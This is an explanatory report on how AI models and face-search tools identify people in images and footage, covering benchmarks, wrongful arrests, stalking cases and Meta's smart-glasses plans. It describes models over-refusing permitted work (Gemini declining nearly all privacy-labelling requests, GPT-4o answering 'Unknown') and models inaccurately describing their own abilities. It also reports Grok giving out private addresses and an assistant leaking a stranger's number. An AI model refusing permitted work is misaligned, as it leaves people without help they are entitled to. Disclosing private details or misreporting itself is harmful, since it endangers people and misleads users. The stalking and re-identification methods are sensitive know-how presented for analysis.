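Claude's responses fit Anthropic's rule against naming anyone. GPT-4.1 was just as strict, even about former president Obama. The other four models named him, so a user refused by one assistant could quickly get the name from another.

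None of the six companies' models named the tester, although the picture he used came up readily in a web search for his name. This agrees with the evidence that models mostly recall famous faces, but the test covered only one face, and the models had no search tool. The tester reasonably used his own picture, since asking the models to name a stranger would have created the problem he was studying. For the same reason, most such comparisons include very few private people.

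Mistral's reply to the tester's picture named Obama, but also included a statement that the model could not identify people in images. That statement may have been a refusal learned in training. Asking an assistant whether it can recognise people is a poor way to find out.

The comparison used one response per model for each picture, which is enough to show a large difference in policy but far too little to estimate an error rate. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

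### Wrong names

The errors in that table matter as much as the refusals. Mistral identified Chan as Sheryl Sandberg, a former colleague of Zuckerberg's who looks nothing like Chan but often appeared in photographs with him. The prompt had asked for names from left to right, so Llama attached each name to the wrong person when it reversed the order. For the poster, Llama and Mistral apparently recognised the title and named actors from earlier films. In these answers, as in those that Bao and colleagues got after swapping the faces in famous photographs, the setting seems to have suggested the name.

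When a picture is harder to identify, an AI model can make a guess with no obvious basis. In *Contrastive Privacy*, a 2026 study of methods for hiding people in images, researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to identify the people in a picture of Leonardo DiCaprio that they had obscured. Gemini named the politician Nigel Farage and the broadcaster Tucker Carlson, then made different guesses when asked again. *Contrastive Privacy* points out that one failed attempt therefore doesn't prove that a picture is safe from identification. A single correct answer also doesn't prove that the model recognised anyone.

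The same experiment is relevant to verification. Gemini struggled to name DiCaprio unprompted, yet it could find reasons for his presence afterwards. If a householder asks "Is it my brother?", the assistant may similarly look for resemblances because the question already suggests an answer. A useful test of verification would include many pairs in which the suggested name is wrong.

Privacy tests tend to overlook the harm of naming the wrong person. If a model names the wrong man in a theft clip, it hasn't disclosed the thief's identity. A score based on correct identifications will therefore count the response as harmless, even though it may harm the man who was named.

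### Connecting clues about invented people

Sun and colleagues built a more systematic test, the MultiPriv benchmark, around 40 invented people. Each person has ten pictures and a written profile, linked by details such as a face, a name, an address or a journey. In the linking tasks, models must determine whether two images show the same person, infer one private detail from another, identify the person a known detail belongs to, or decide whether a text and a picture concern the same individual. Some of these tasks require several steps. Other tasks, built on 1,119 further images, only require models to find private information or read it out. The benchmark has 7,414 questions in English and Chinese, and the researchers ran it on more than 50 models.

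The table shows two accuracy scores for the models on the linking tasks. Overall accuracy counts a refusal as a failure to complete the task, so a cautious model scores low. Accuracy on only the questions a model answered gives a better idea of what it could do.

| Model | Correct, all questions | Correct when it answered | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 87% | 88% | 1% |
| Llama 4 | 84% | 85% | 0% |
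| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83% | 87% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 92% | 39% |
| GPT-5 | 46% | 91% | 45% |

On the first measure, GPT-5 appears about half as good as Qwen3-VL at linking clues. The second measure suggests that most of the difference comes from refusals. It probably overstates GPT-5's ability somewhat, because the questions a model agrees to answer may be easier than the ones it refuses. Even so, GPT-5 could show considerable ability if its training changed or someone got round its refusals.

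GPT-5's refusals also depended on how long it was set to reason. It refused about 30% of the linking questions at the low setting, 50% at medium and 68% at high. Longer reasoning seems to have given it more chance to detect a privacy problem. Claude Sonnet 4 changed little between settings. The Qwen3-VL models that reason at length were generally better at linking than the versions that don't. An operator who chooses a lower setting to save money may therefore get a less cautious assistant without knowing it.

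Refusal rates also varied by language, but not in a consistent direction. At medium effort, GPT-5 refused 56% of the Chinese questions and 43% of the English ones, but at low effort it refused more often in English. Phi-3.5-Vision, a small Microsoft model, refused 28% in Chinese and 8% in English on the same material. Privacy rules don't change when a user switches language, so testing only in English could miss or exaggerate a weakness.

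Using invented people is sensible because it lets researchers study exposure without exposing anyone real. It also makes the task simpler than it would be in real life. The benchmark supplies relevant documents and pictures that can be linked, whereas a householder may have only one dark clip and perhaps a first name. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that real cases would involve noisier and less complete evidence, and their test did not include external databases or agents.

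MultiPriv's scoring has two further weaknesses as a guide to how an assistant should behave. It counts a wrong link the same as a refusal, though accusing the wrong person is clearly worse than staying silent. It also counts every refusal as protection, though some of the same tasks could be legitimate, such as when a family asks which of its own scanned documents belong to which relative. MultiPriv measures how much private information someone could extract by misusing an assistant, so a low score could mean that the assistant has good judgment or that it is merely unhelpful.

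### Models retrained to know one person

All these refusals depend on users leaving the model as its developer trained it. In *DP²-VL*, Miao, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when someone further trains an open model on pictures of a particular target. Their dataset has seven scenarios. People appear alone in one, with possessions such as cars and pets in another, and with a partner, relatives, friends, classmates or colleagues in the other five. Each scenario has ten identities, with about 25 pictures of each, divided between training and testing.

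After the extra training, the open model LLaVA gave the target's identity, or a detail tied to it, in 94% of tests with general prompts and 95% with more pointed ones. The test pictures were new to the model. Miao and colleagues also ran experiments on Qwen-VL and MiniGPT-v2. The result is more relevant to stalking than tests on film stars are, because it concerns people whom no general assistant would recognise.

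The study doesn't measure how often ChatGPT or Claude would name someone, since the researchers did not test a deployed assistant as its developer supplies it. The three models they tested are also old. Because the test pictures show people from the training set, the success rate doesn't show how often a retrained model would give the target's name to a stranger. In one set of trials with heavily blurred pictures, the model tended to repeat what it had memorised whatever picture it was shown, which is a hint that misnaming strangers could be a problem.

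The study was designed to test a defence in which owners alter their photographs almost invisibly before posting them. When every training picture was protected, the success rate fell to 2% for general prompts and 7% for pointed ones. With 80% of the pictures protected, it was still 51% and 66%. Most people already have unaltered pictures online, many of them posted by somebody else, so the defence would help them much less than it did when every picture was protected.

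### Refusing what the rules allow

Refusals can block useful work, which a count of successful refusals doesn't measure. *PriCBMs* (2026), a study of software that detects private content in pictures, asked models to pick the privacy categories that applied to each image from a fixed list. Such software could warn people before they post a revealing photograph. Gemini 3.6 Flash refused 92% of the requests on one set of images and 99% on another. The researchers suggest that built-in safety mechanisms may be the cause, but they did not confirm this.

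A few of those refusals may have been defensible, if a category required a sensitive judgement about the person pictured, but it is hard to believe that 99% were. The request didn't ask for anyone's name, and the label "face" or "address" reveals nothing that the user can't already see. This looks like *over-refusal*, which means declining a request that the rules, properly read, allow. By contrast, the older Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low refusal rate on MultiPriv, but the two tests asked different things, so they can't establish a trend.

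*MMPB* (2025), which tests whether models can work with a user's own people and possessions, documents GPT-4o answering "Unknown" when asked to verify whether a person shown in a labelled reference picture appeared in another image. That answer would be little help to a householder comparing a visitor with a photograph of his brother. It also suggests that the model compared the images and could not tell, when it may have declined to compare them.

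The researchers printed GPT-4o's explanation, which cited safety constraints rather than a lack of ability. This is plausible given how OpenAI trained its models to treat faces, but it is the model's own account, and models can be wrong about their own rules, as Mistral's reply to the tester's photograph shows. Comparing GPT-4o's answers about people with its answers about pets or objects would provide better evidence.

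### Video and agents

The most relevant tests on real video measure something other than whether a model names a person on screen. *Benchmarking the Trustworthiness in Multimodal LLMs for Video Understanding* (2025) showed models videos of celebrities and asked for private details such as telephone numbers, home addresses and email addresses. Two open models, ShareGPT4Video-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-72B, refused every request when the prompt gave the fullest context. In another version of the address question, ShareGPT4Video refused 100% of the time and Gemini 1.5 Pro 80%.

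These results don't show that the small open model protects people better than Gemini did. The researchers measured only the refusal rate, and they detected refusals partly by searching for stock phrases of apology. A model that refuses because it has understood very little therefore scores the same as one that refuses because it recognises a private matter. Results for celebrities are also a poor guide to how models treat strangers, and a user can ask for a famous person's address without a video.

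The nearest evidence for assistants that act on a computer is *MLA-Trust* (2025), which tested agents that operate ordinary screens and apps. On one group of privacy requests, Gemini 2.0 Flash refused 68%, GPT-4 Turbo 65% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 55%. On another, the same models refused 35%, 39% and 34%. Refusal rates differed more between the two groups of requests than between models, so a single refusal rate for privacy would mean little. These requests did not involve people in footage, and the models are several generations old.

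*AgentDoxx* tests newer agents with web search, so it comes closer to the danger of identification, but it starts from written interviews. A 2026 pilot that tested Claude Opus 4.6 on pictures was too small to give a reliable rate, but it suggests that a model that refuses to identify people by their faces may still identify them from context. No published test appears to have given a current assistant footage of consenting private people and a search tool, asked it to find out who they are, and counted correct names, wrong names and refusals separately.

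## The record of police, journalistic and private investigations

Police, journalists and volunteers have been naming people in footage for years, mostly with face-search software and many hours of human work. General-purpose AI assistants have played little part so far, but these investigations show what can happen after someone acts on a name, which tests of assistants don't measure.

### What police forces report

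New York detectives sent their face-search unit 7,024 requests in 2018. The unit found possible matches in 1,851 cases, and 998 arrests followed, according to a 2019 newspaper article in which James O'Neill, then the police commissioner, defended the technology. Miami police ran 2,500 searches between 2020 and 2024, which led to at least 186 arrests and 50 convictions, according to a Washington Post investigation summarized in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI. An arrest doesn't prove that the match was right. Prosecutors also drop cases for many reasons, so the people without convictions were not necessarily innocent.

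London's Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces with live cameras in the year to September 2025 and made 962 arrests as a result. Its annual report lists ten false alerts out of roughly 2,000. That number is low in large part because each deployment has a limited watchlist and an officer compares the faces before stopping anyone. Eight of the ten false alerts involved Black people, which is worrying, but ten cases are too few to establish a rate. The figures also can't show how many wanted people walked past unrecognised.

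### Missing children and abuse victims

In April 2018, Delhi police reported that face recognition had identified 2,930 missing children in four days, from photographs of about 45,000 children living in care homes. Later that year, they told the Delhi High Court that the software was 2% accurate. In 2019, the responsible ministry said that the software could not distinguish boys from girls. Some of the matches may have been real, but the widely reported figure of 2,930 was the number of matches, not the number of children who had gone home.

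US Homeland Security Investigations was more careful when it reported 311 "probable" identifications of unknown victims from a 2023 operation on old child abuse material. In an earlier case, in 2019, one of its agents had abuse images that also showed a man's face. A search with Clearview AI returned a photograph from a bodybuilding fair in Las Vegas, with the same man in the background behind a company's stall. The agent contacted the company, got a name and checked it against other evidence. The man received a 35-year sentence. The search relied on the kind of scraped gallery that European regulators have ruled unlawful, so a ban on such galleries would also prevent searches like this one.

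### A witness on a bodycam

Identifying people in footage can help defence lawyers too. After a fatal car crash in Florida in 2017, prosecutors charged Andrew Conlyn with vehicular homicide. Conlyn said he had been the passenger and that a passer-by had pulled him from the wreck. A police bodycam had filmed this man, but the officers had not recorded his name. Conlyn's lawyer got access to Clearview, searched with a still from the bodycam and found the man, who confirmed Conlyn's account. Prosecutors dropped the case.

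If the match here had been wrong, a stranger would probably have received one puzzling phone call, but the same error in a search for a suspect could have put him in jail.

Much defence work on bodycam video doesn't require anyone's name. JusticeText, a service for public defenders, transcribes recordings so that a lawyer can search hours of footage for a particular exchange, such as an officer asking for consent to a search.

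### Journalists and volunteers

In 2018, the BBC's Africa Eye team investigated a video of soldiers killing two women and two children, which Cameroon's government had dismissed as fake. The journalists matched a mountain ridge in the background to a place in northern Cameroon and used buildings and shadows to date the killings to the spring of 2015. They then identified soldiers from their weapons, spoken nicknames and social media profiles. This was contextual identification, and other people could check each clue. In 2020, a Cameroonian military court sentenced four soldiers to ten years in prison.

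After the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, volunteers known as Sedition Hunters gave each unknown rioter a nickname and collected every picture of that person from the available video. They therefore re-identified a person across footage before learning the name, if they learned it at all. The group asked members to send names to the FBI and not to publish them. An FBI face search using a picture of one rioter, Stephen Chase Randolph, led to his girlfriend's Instagram account. Undercover agents then visited him at work, where he talked about having been at the Capitol.

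Other people identified rioters less carefully. One rioter who threw a fire extinguisher at police wore a hat marked "CFD", and strangers online named him as David Quintavalle, a retired Chicago firefighter. Quintavalle had been in Chicago that day. Prosecutors charged a different man, who had retired from the fire department in Chester, Pennsylvania.

The best-known mistake of this kind followed the Boston Marathon bombing of April 2013. When the FBI released pictures of two suspects, Reddit and Twitter users wrongly identified one of them as Sunil Tripathi, a Brown University student who had been missing for a month. A false rumour that police had named him over the radio seemed to confirm the guess. Strangers sent abusive messages to his family, who were still searching for him. Searchers found his body in a Providence river days later, and Reddit's general manager apologised.

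Boston's police commissioner said face recognition hadn't identified the bombers either, although official databases contained pictures of both. The crowd's evidence against Tripathi was little more than a resemblance and the fact that he was missing, but it looked stronger because thousands of people were repeating his name.

### Robert Williams: from a still to a cell

The arrest of Robert Williams is unusually well documented because his lawsuit made police records public. On 2 October 2018, a man in a baseball cap took five watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. The camera recorded in high definition, but the man was far away, poorly lit and mostly looking down. King (2023), in *Expert Witness Report by Dr. Michael C King*, estimated that the man's face measured only 43 by 44 pixels in the still that police searched, with 17 to 20 pixels between the eyes. Vendors had told King that 35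 pixels could give reliable results if the image was otherwise nearly ideal. Williams's lawyers hired King, a biometrics researcher, but he relied heavily on police records and testimony.

In March 2019, Detroit police sent three stills to the Michigan State Police, where an analyst chose one. Her system searched about 49 million photographs with two algorithms. Each returned 243 candidates, as it always did when it returned any. The photo from Williams's expired driving licence ranked ninth on one list, and he was not on the other. His current licence photo was also among those searched but appeared on neither list. A separate search of an FBI database returned no candidates.

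The analyst rated the still "poor". Eight of the thirteen features on her comparison form were wholly or partly hidden, and she recorded the other five as apparently consistent with Williams. Her supervisor approved the match four minutes after receiving it. The report sent to Detroit warned in capital letters that it was neither a positive identification nor probable cause for an arrest.

According to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023), a shop assistant had spoken to the thief face to face for about 25 seconds but never took part in a line-up. The detective instead showed six photographs to a security contractor who had only watched the footage. She chose Williams after comparing the photographs with a still she had brought, in effect repeating the software's comparison with the same poor evidence. She already knew that face recognition had produced a match, and the detective stood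 nearby while she chose.

The complaint alleges that the detective called the search result a "hit" in the warrant request and did not disclose that the contractor had never seen the thief in person. A magistrate issued the warrant. On 9 January 2020, police arrested Williams outside his home in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. The detective soon accepted that Williams was the wrong man. According to the complaint, Williams had been driving home from work outside Detroit at the time of the theft, and police already had a number plate from related thefts, which was not connected to him.

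### The rules Detroit accepted

Detroit settled in June 2024 without admitting liability. White (2024) reported in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* that the city paid Williams $300,000. The agreement, part of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (2024), has a rule for almost every step that went wrong.

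| What happened to Williams | Rule in the settlement |
|---|---|
| Police searched for a shoplifter | Searches only for robbery, sexual assault, aggravated assault, homicide or first-degree home invasion |
| The analyst used a poor image | Examiners must reject unsuitable images and record flaws in those they use |
| His current photo did not match | The report must give the number and dates of the person's other photos in the database |
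| One supervisor approved the match | A second examiner and a supervisor must both sign |
| A line-up followed from the match alone | A supervisor must first find independent, reliable evidence; the matched photo may not appear |
| The contractor had only seen the footage | Only someone who saw the suspect in person may choose; an officer who does not know which person is the suspect shows the photos one at a time |
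| Police relied on a match and a line-up | A warrant request needs further independent evidence and two commanders' approval |
| The magistrate saw little of the search's weakness | The search report must accompany the warrant request, and prosecutors receive it if charges follow |

Detroit police may use face recognition on a still from a video but not on the video itself, live or recorded. The city also agreed to audit arrests and warrants that followed face searches since 2017, and the court can enforce the agreement for four years. Police need to keep the required log for only one year, which limits its use in cases like that of Williams, who sued more than two years after the search that led to his arrest.

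### At least sixteen known arrests

In June 2026, the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest Due to False Facial Recognition Match* (2026) put the number of known wrongful arrests involving facial recognition in the United States at 15. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) describes the 2024 arrest of Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud by police in Florence, Kentucky. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. Kentucky is not in the ACLU's June list of states, so this case would bring the total to at least 16. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports at least nine documented cases as of March 2026. The total therefore depends on what each organisation counts and when.

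Yu and Wessler, in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance on facial recognition technology*, name 14 of these people, most of them Black. In at least seven cases, a tainted line-up contributed to the arrest. A witness who sees the software's lookalike among five random faces will tend to choose the lookalike. Police also overlooked obvious differences between the suspects and the people they arrested. The man police wanted when they arrested Trevis Williams was eight inches shorter than Williams and weighed seventy pounds less. Porcha Woodruff was visibly pregnant, in her eighth month, when officers came for her.

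The case of Kimberlee Williams, who is not related to Robert, shows how the source of an identification can be lost as the name is passed on. A bank investigator emailed a picture of a fraud suspect to a national list of police and private investigators. Somebody on the list ran a face search and replied with her name. The investigator told police in one Maryland county that face recognition had produced the name, but told police in two others only that someone had "recognized" her as a suspect in the first county's case. Police compared the pictures themselves and obtained warrants. Williams, who lived in Oklahoma and had never visited Maryland, spent six months in jail. The source of an assistant's guess could be lost in the same way if a user emailed the name without saying where it came from.

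Private matches can also reach police directly. Reno officers arrested Jason Killinger in 2023 after a casino's system flagged him. Burt (2026) reports in *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD reliance on third-party LFR match* that the ACLU and the Innocence Project have taken up his case. *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake launches $10 million lawsuit* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that US Marshals arrested Angela Lipps in Tennessee in July 2025 on a warrant from Fargo, North Dakota, and that she is suing for $10 million after about six months in jail.

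### Rite Aid's shop cameras

A false match can harm an innocent person even when nobody calls the police. Between 2012 and 2020, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of shops to spot people it suspected of theft or other trouble. In December 2023, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches. Employees followed customers, searched them, ordered them to leave or accused them in front of friends and family. In one incident, staff stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl.

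According to the FTC's complaint, Rite Aid built its gallery partly from blurry camera images and employees' phone pictures, and did not test the system's accuracy before using it. Staff generally received alerts without a score showing how close the match was. Over five days, the system produced more than 900 alerts for a single gallery picture in over 130 shops from New York to Seattle, which one person could hardly have visited in that time. False matches were also more likely in shops in mainly Black and Asian areas.

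Rite Aid disputed the allegations and said it had ended the program, which it called a pilot, years earlier. The settlement banned the company for five years from using face recognition for security and required it to delete the images and any algorithms built from them. A shop assistant has no way to investigate an alert before the customer leaves, so even a clear instruction to treat alerts as leads would not have helped much.

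### What police do with bodycam video

On the advice of its ethics board, Axon, the largest American supplier of body cameras, promised in 2019 not to put face matching on them. In December 2025, it began testing face matching with police in Edmonton, Canada. About 50 officers wore the cameras, and software compared the footage with a watchlist of about 7,000 people, including those whom police had flagged as dangerous and those with serious outstanding warrants. Officers in the field received no alerts, and specialists checked the results afterwards.

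This was a sensible way to count false matches without stopping anyone, but it meant scanning the faces of bystanders, victims and witnesses who had not agreed to take part. Alberta's privacy commissioner received the force's privacy assessment only as the trial was being announced, and objected that police had not waited for her review. Barry Friedman, who had chaired Axon's ethics board, criticised the company for going ahead without enough public debate or outside scrutiny. The force planned to study the results before deciding whether to continue.

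Police already use AI-written reports regularly. Axon's Draft One, released in 2024, turns bodycam audio into a draft police report for the officer to correct and sign. It did not make report writing faster in a randomised trial in Manchester, New Hampshire. Drafts can also contain mistakes. In Heber City, Utah, a tool on trial produced a report that said an officer had turned into a frog, because a Disney film had been playing in the background. Any officer would catch that error, but a shouted name attached to the wrong man would be harder to notice because the draft would look ordinary.

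The Electronic Frontier Foundation found in 2025 that Draft One did not keep its original drafts, so a defence lawyer could not tell which words came from the officer. Since January 2026, California law has required police to disclose any use of AI in a report and to keep the first draft. The lawyer can then check whether anyone in the recording said a name that appears in the draft.

Redaction before public release is the clearest case for tracking people without naming them. The software has to find each face and track it through every frame so that an editor can blur a victim and leave an officer visible. A ten-minute recording at 30 frames per second has 18,000 frames. If the software misses a face in 0.1% of them, the face is visible in 18 frames, and one may be enough to identify the person. Seattle police avoided the problem in 2015 by blurring whole videos and removing the sound,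 which left the public with little to see. An assistant that refused to track anyone would make careful redaction harder without protecting anyone.

### Safeguards on paper

The more successful investigators, the agent in the abuse case and Conlyn's lawyer, each had a particular crime to investigate and a lawful way to run the search. They used the match to decide where to look next, then found evidence that did not depend on the picture. Such evidence can include a phone record or an alibi, but not a line-up built around the match.

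A log and disclosure to the accused matter because they let someone outside the investigation find a mistake. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a New Jersey appeals court ordered prosecutors to give a defendant information about the face search that led to him, including the software's error rates. Such disclosure is far from routine. In Miami, police told fewer than 7% of defendants that they had used face search.

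Civil liberties groups object that officers often ignore these safeguards. Officers arrested Robert Williams on the basis of a face search despite the warning in capital letters. According to his complaint, Detroit had stopped allowing such searches for non-violent thefts four months earlier, in September 2019. Florence police also had a policy of treating matches only as leads, according to Osorio's lawsuit. In November 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss that suit, ruling that police may not arrest someone on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) describes the same failure in Florida.

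Police and their supporters reply that the investigators are at fault. Detroit's chief lawyer told Cities Today that Williams's arrest resulted from "shoddy investigation – not faulty technology", and that the department had disciplined several members. *Peepers & Pixels* (2025) argues that critics who blame the software alone misunderstand a tool meant to support a normal investigation, in which human experts check the image and the candidate matches.

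A competent detective could have prevented most of these wrongful arrests. But the facial recognition software also made the bad police work more likely, because a lookalike chosen from 49 million photographs is far more convincing than an ordinary wrong suspect. Under Detroit's newer rules, a detective can't hold a line-up or get a warrant until someone else has approved the evidence. These rules are promising because they don't rely on the detective remembering a warning.

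### Successes and errors that nobody counts

Police choose which successes to publish and usually count arrests. They rarely report how many cases they would have solved anyway, or how many hours they spent on false leads. A fair comparison would need similar cases in which detectives did not use face search.

Errors can stay hidden for years. Police arrested Kimberlee Williams in June 2021, but the ACLU publicised her case only in April 2026. Robert Williams's arrest was the first to become public, according to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*, although police had wrongly arrested Nijeer Parks and Michael Oliver the year before his. Someone who has no alibi, accepts a plea deal or never learns about the search may not appear on any list of wrongful arrests. Even if the number of police searches were known, dividing the 16 known cases by it would therefore understate the error rate.

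Mistakes in private investigations are even harder to count, because when a shopkeeper or neighbour acts on a wrong name from an assistant, there may be no warrant, charge or court file. The person they suspect may never find out why they were suspected.

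## The record of stalking, harassment and covert identification

Most stalking victims know their stalker, so the stalker often wants something other than a name from footage. The developers' clearest restrictions are on naming people from their faces, which mainly protect people from strangers.

### How common stalking is, and who does it

The Home Office's *Biggest shake-up of stalking laws in over a decade* (2026) estimates that about 1.9 million people in England and Wales, or 3.9% of those aged 16 and over, experienced stalking in the year to March 2026. The Office for National Statistics had put the previous year's figure at 2.9%. Changes to the survey may account for some of the rise, since the Office for National Statistics' *Crime in England and Wales* warns that they probably affected its 2026 estimate for domestic abuse. In the United States, 22.5% of women and 9.7% of men have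 experienced stalking at some point in their lives, according to VAWnet's *National Intimate Partner and Sexual Violence Survey* (2025).

The most detailed figures on offenders come from a 2019 American government survey, which the U.S. Department of Justice's *Office on Violence Against Women's Grant Funds Used to Address Stalking* (2022) reproduces. The survey counted as stalking repeated unwanted behaviour that frightened or seriously distressed the victim, or would have frightened a reasonable person. About 3.4 million people had experienced this within a year. Two-thirds knew the stalker, with 38% saying it was an acquaintance, 25% a current or former partner and 5% a relative. The stalker was a stranger to 18%, and 14% could not tell what relationship, if any, they had with the person.

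Stalkers used technology in 80% of cases, but most of it was ordinary. Two-thirds of the victims in those cases received unwanted calls or messages, 32% said the stalker watched them through social media, and 14% said the stalker tracked them with a device or an app. The survey had no category for face search and took place before chatbots could analyze video, so it can't show how often stalkers use either today.

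### What each answer gives a stalker

A person's name is most useful to someone who doesn't already know them. In the United States, a stranger with a full name and a rough location can often find the person's address, telephone number and relatives' names through people-search sites, which compile profiles from public records and commercial data.

A stalker who learns where someone works can wait for them there. In 1999, Liam Youens, who knew Amy Boyer's name because they had gone to the same school, paid an internet investigation company, Docusearch, to find out where she worked. A subcontractor got the answer by telephoning Boyer under a pretext, and Youens shot her dead as she left work. In *Remsburg v. Docusearch* (2003), the New Hampshire Supreme Court held that investigators owe a duty of care to the people whose details they sell, because stalking is a foreseeable result.

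Stored doorbell clips can reveal a victim's routine, which lets a stalker know when to wait for them. A stalker who asks an assistant about the clips may never need the victim's name.

A person's current location is the most immediately dangerous answer an assistant can give, and footage can reveal it without any face recognition. In 2019, a man in Tokyo identified a pop singer's railway station by comparing the reflection in her eyes in a selfie with street-level pictures online. He worked out where in her building she lived from the curtains and daylight in videos she had filmed at home, then waited for her and attacked her. This took him patient work, but models such as OpenAI's o3 can do much of such searching quickly.

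Different stalkers gain from different answers:

| Answer | Stranger who has seen the victim once | Former partner whose victim has moved away |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Leads to most other details | Already known |
| Workplace | Somewhere to find the victim again | Valuable if the victim has changed jobs |
| Routine | Shows when the victim is alone | Old knowledge may be out of date |
| Current location | Allows immediate contact | Often the main thing missing |

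Many stalkers press their victim's friends or family to find out where the victim is. In the American survey, 42% of victims of traditional stalking, which means following, waiting and similar behaviour offline, said their stalker had done this.

A ban on naming does little to protect these victims. For example, a woman who has left a violent husband might appear in a friend's video of a birthday party. The husband can upload the video with her name and ask which street is visible through the window. He can also give the assistant her photograph and a hundred clips from a town's public webcams and ask which ones she is in. An assistant could provide both the location and the re-identification without breaking a rule against naming people. Claude's 2024 instructions let it discuss a person the user had named, so they would not have prevented it from answering the husband's first question.

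### Face search in private hands

Face search has been available to the public for about a decade. In 2016, users of a Russian message board took pictures of women from pornography and ran them through FindFace, an app that matched faces to profiles on the social network VKontakte. They published the women's profiles and sent the pictures to the women's relatives and friends. FindFace no longer offers the service to the public.

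PimEyes is the best-known successor. A user uploads a photograph, and the site returns other pictures that it matches to the same face, with links to the pages where they appear. Those pages often name the person, although PimEyes itself does not. When the *New York Times* tried it on a dozen of its own journalists in 2022, with their consent, it found pictures of all of them, including some they had never seen. It worked even on photographs of them in sunglasses or masks.

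PimEyes says people should use the service to find pictures of themselves. Cher Scarlett, a software engineer, did so in 2022 and found explicit images from a coercive episode when she was 19. Anyone else with a photograph of her could have made the same search. In 2023, the news site 404 Media reported on a TikTok account that used face search to name ordinary people who had appeared in viral videos, for an audience of about 90,000. PimEyes began blocking searches for children's faces later that year, after reports that the site could expose them.

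These cases show exposure and harassment more clearly than physical stalking. A victim usually can't find out how a stalker learned her name, and the search leaves no trace she could see.

### I-XRAY

In 2024, two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, showed how easily these services could be combined. Their project, I-XRAY, connected the camera in Meta's Ray-Ban glasses to face search and people-search sites, and used a language model to sort through the results. When the wearer looked at a stranger, a phone displayed a likely name, often with details such as a home address or the names of relatives. In their video, the students greet people on public transport as if they had met before, and some of those people believe them.

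Every component was already on sale. The students removed the manual work and made the photograph hard to notice. Their video shows the successes, so it does not measure accuracy, and the system would have found less in countries without American-style people-search sites. They did not release the software, and they published advice on removing personal details from the services it used.

*Meta's smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* (Horne, 2026) reports that some owners disable the glasses' recording light to film covertly.

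### Chatbots that gave out addresses

Once a stalker has a person's name, an assistant with web search can look up their address, as a people-search site would. In December 2025, the news site Futurism gave xAI's Grok the names of 33 people who were not public figures and asked for their addresses. Grok returned ten current home addresses, seven outdated ones and four correct workplaces. In about a dozen other cases, it gave details of different people with the same name. Futurism also tried other leading chatbots, which refused. Grok did not follow even xAI's general privacy rule in this test.

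The wrong addresses are also dangerous, because a stalker who trusts one will go to someone else's home. Such mistakes can happen even when the user isn't hostile. In June 2025, the *Guardian* reported that Meta's WhatsApp assistant had given a stranger's private mobile number to a man who wanted a train company's helpline.

A stalker can also use a chatbot to spread an address he already has. James Florence, a Massachusetts man who pleaded guilty to cyberstalking in 2025, set up chatbots that impersonated a university professor and invited men to her home. He supplied the address himself, so a rule against looking up addresses would not have stopped him.

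Futurism's test began with typed names. Starting from footage would add one step, finding the name through face search or a clue such as a name badge. Both methods already work often enough that combining either with a lookup by name is dangerous.

### Meta's NameTag

In February 2026, the *New York Times* reported that Meta planned to build face recognition into its glasses, possibly within the year. The glasses would identify people nearby and give the wearer information about them in real time, according to EPIC's *Senators Demand Answers on Meta's Plans for Facial Recognition 'Smart' Glasses* (2026). In March, three senators wrote to Meta to ask how it would obtain consent, handle biometric data, test for bias and prevent misuse (Biometric Update's *Senators press Meta on facial recognition plans for smart glasses*). In April, more than 70 advocacy groups demanded that Meta drop the feature,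 called NameTag, warning that stalkers and abusers could use it to identify strangers silently (EPIC's *WIRED* (2026)).

On 4 June, *WIRED* reported that much of NameTag was already on people's phones. Its journalists had examined the Meta AI app, which is used with the glasses and had more than 50 million downloads. According to Horne's account of the findings, Meta had added three dormant AI models to the app as early as January. One detected faces, another cropped them, and the third turned them into biometric data that the app could compare with faceprints stored on the phone. If switched on, the system would apparently have alerted the wearer to each match. A May version of the app renamed the feature "Connections" and invited users to "remember the people you met".

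Meta spokesperson Ryan Daniels replied that the code was "merely evidence" that the company was exploring such features, that nothing had shipped to consumers and that Meta had made no final decision. The company also denied building a central face database. Andy Stone, its communications chief, called the feature "purely exploratory", according to SmarterArticles' *Meta Built Face Recognition for Smart Glasses* (2026). Meta was right that no customer could use NameTag, but it had delivered the components to millions of customers while publicly describing face recognition as something it was still thinking through.

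Meta removed the code on 5 June, one day after the report, and denied that the timing was related (Constantin, 2026, *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app*).

The "Connections" wording suggests that the glasses would recognise only people the wearer has met. That would prevent them from naming a stranger on a train, but it is weak protection given the figures on stalking, because the people a wearer has met would include his former partner. The glasses could pick her out of a crowd in a city she had moved to without telling him. Constantin adds that the system also stored unrecognised faces on the phone, which might let a wearer re-identify a woman he had seen once, even if he never learned her name.

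Meta continued to work on related ideas. A patent published in August describes a system that recognises the people in the frame, clips the moments when they do something, and combines the clips into a highlight reel. *Meta Patents AI Glasses to Use Facial Recognition to Identify People* (Cox, 2026) reports that the patent uses a dinner party as its example. Companies patent many things they never sell, so this is weak evidence of a coming product. Still, the system would produce an index of what each person did and when, and a jealous partner could misuse that index even if it was made as a pleasant record of a party.

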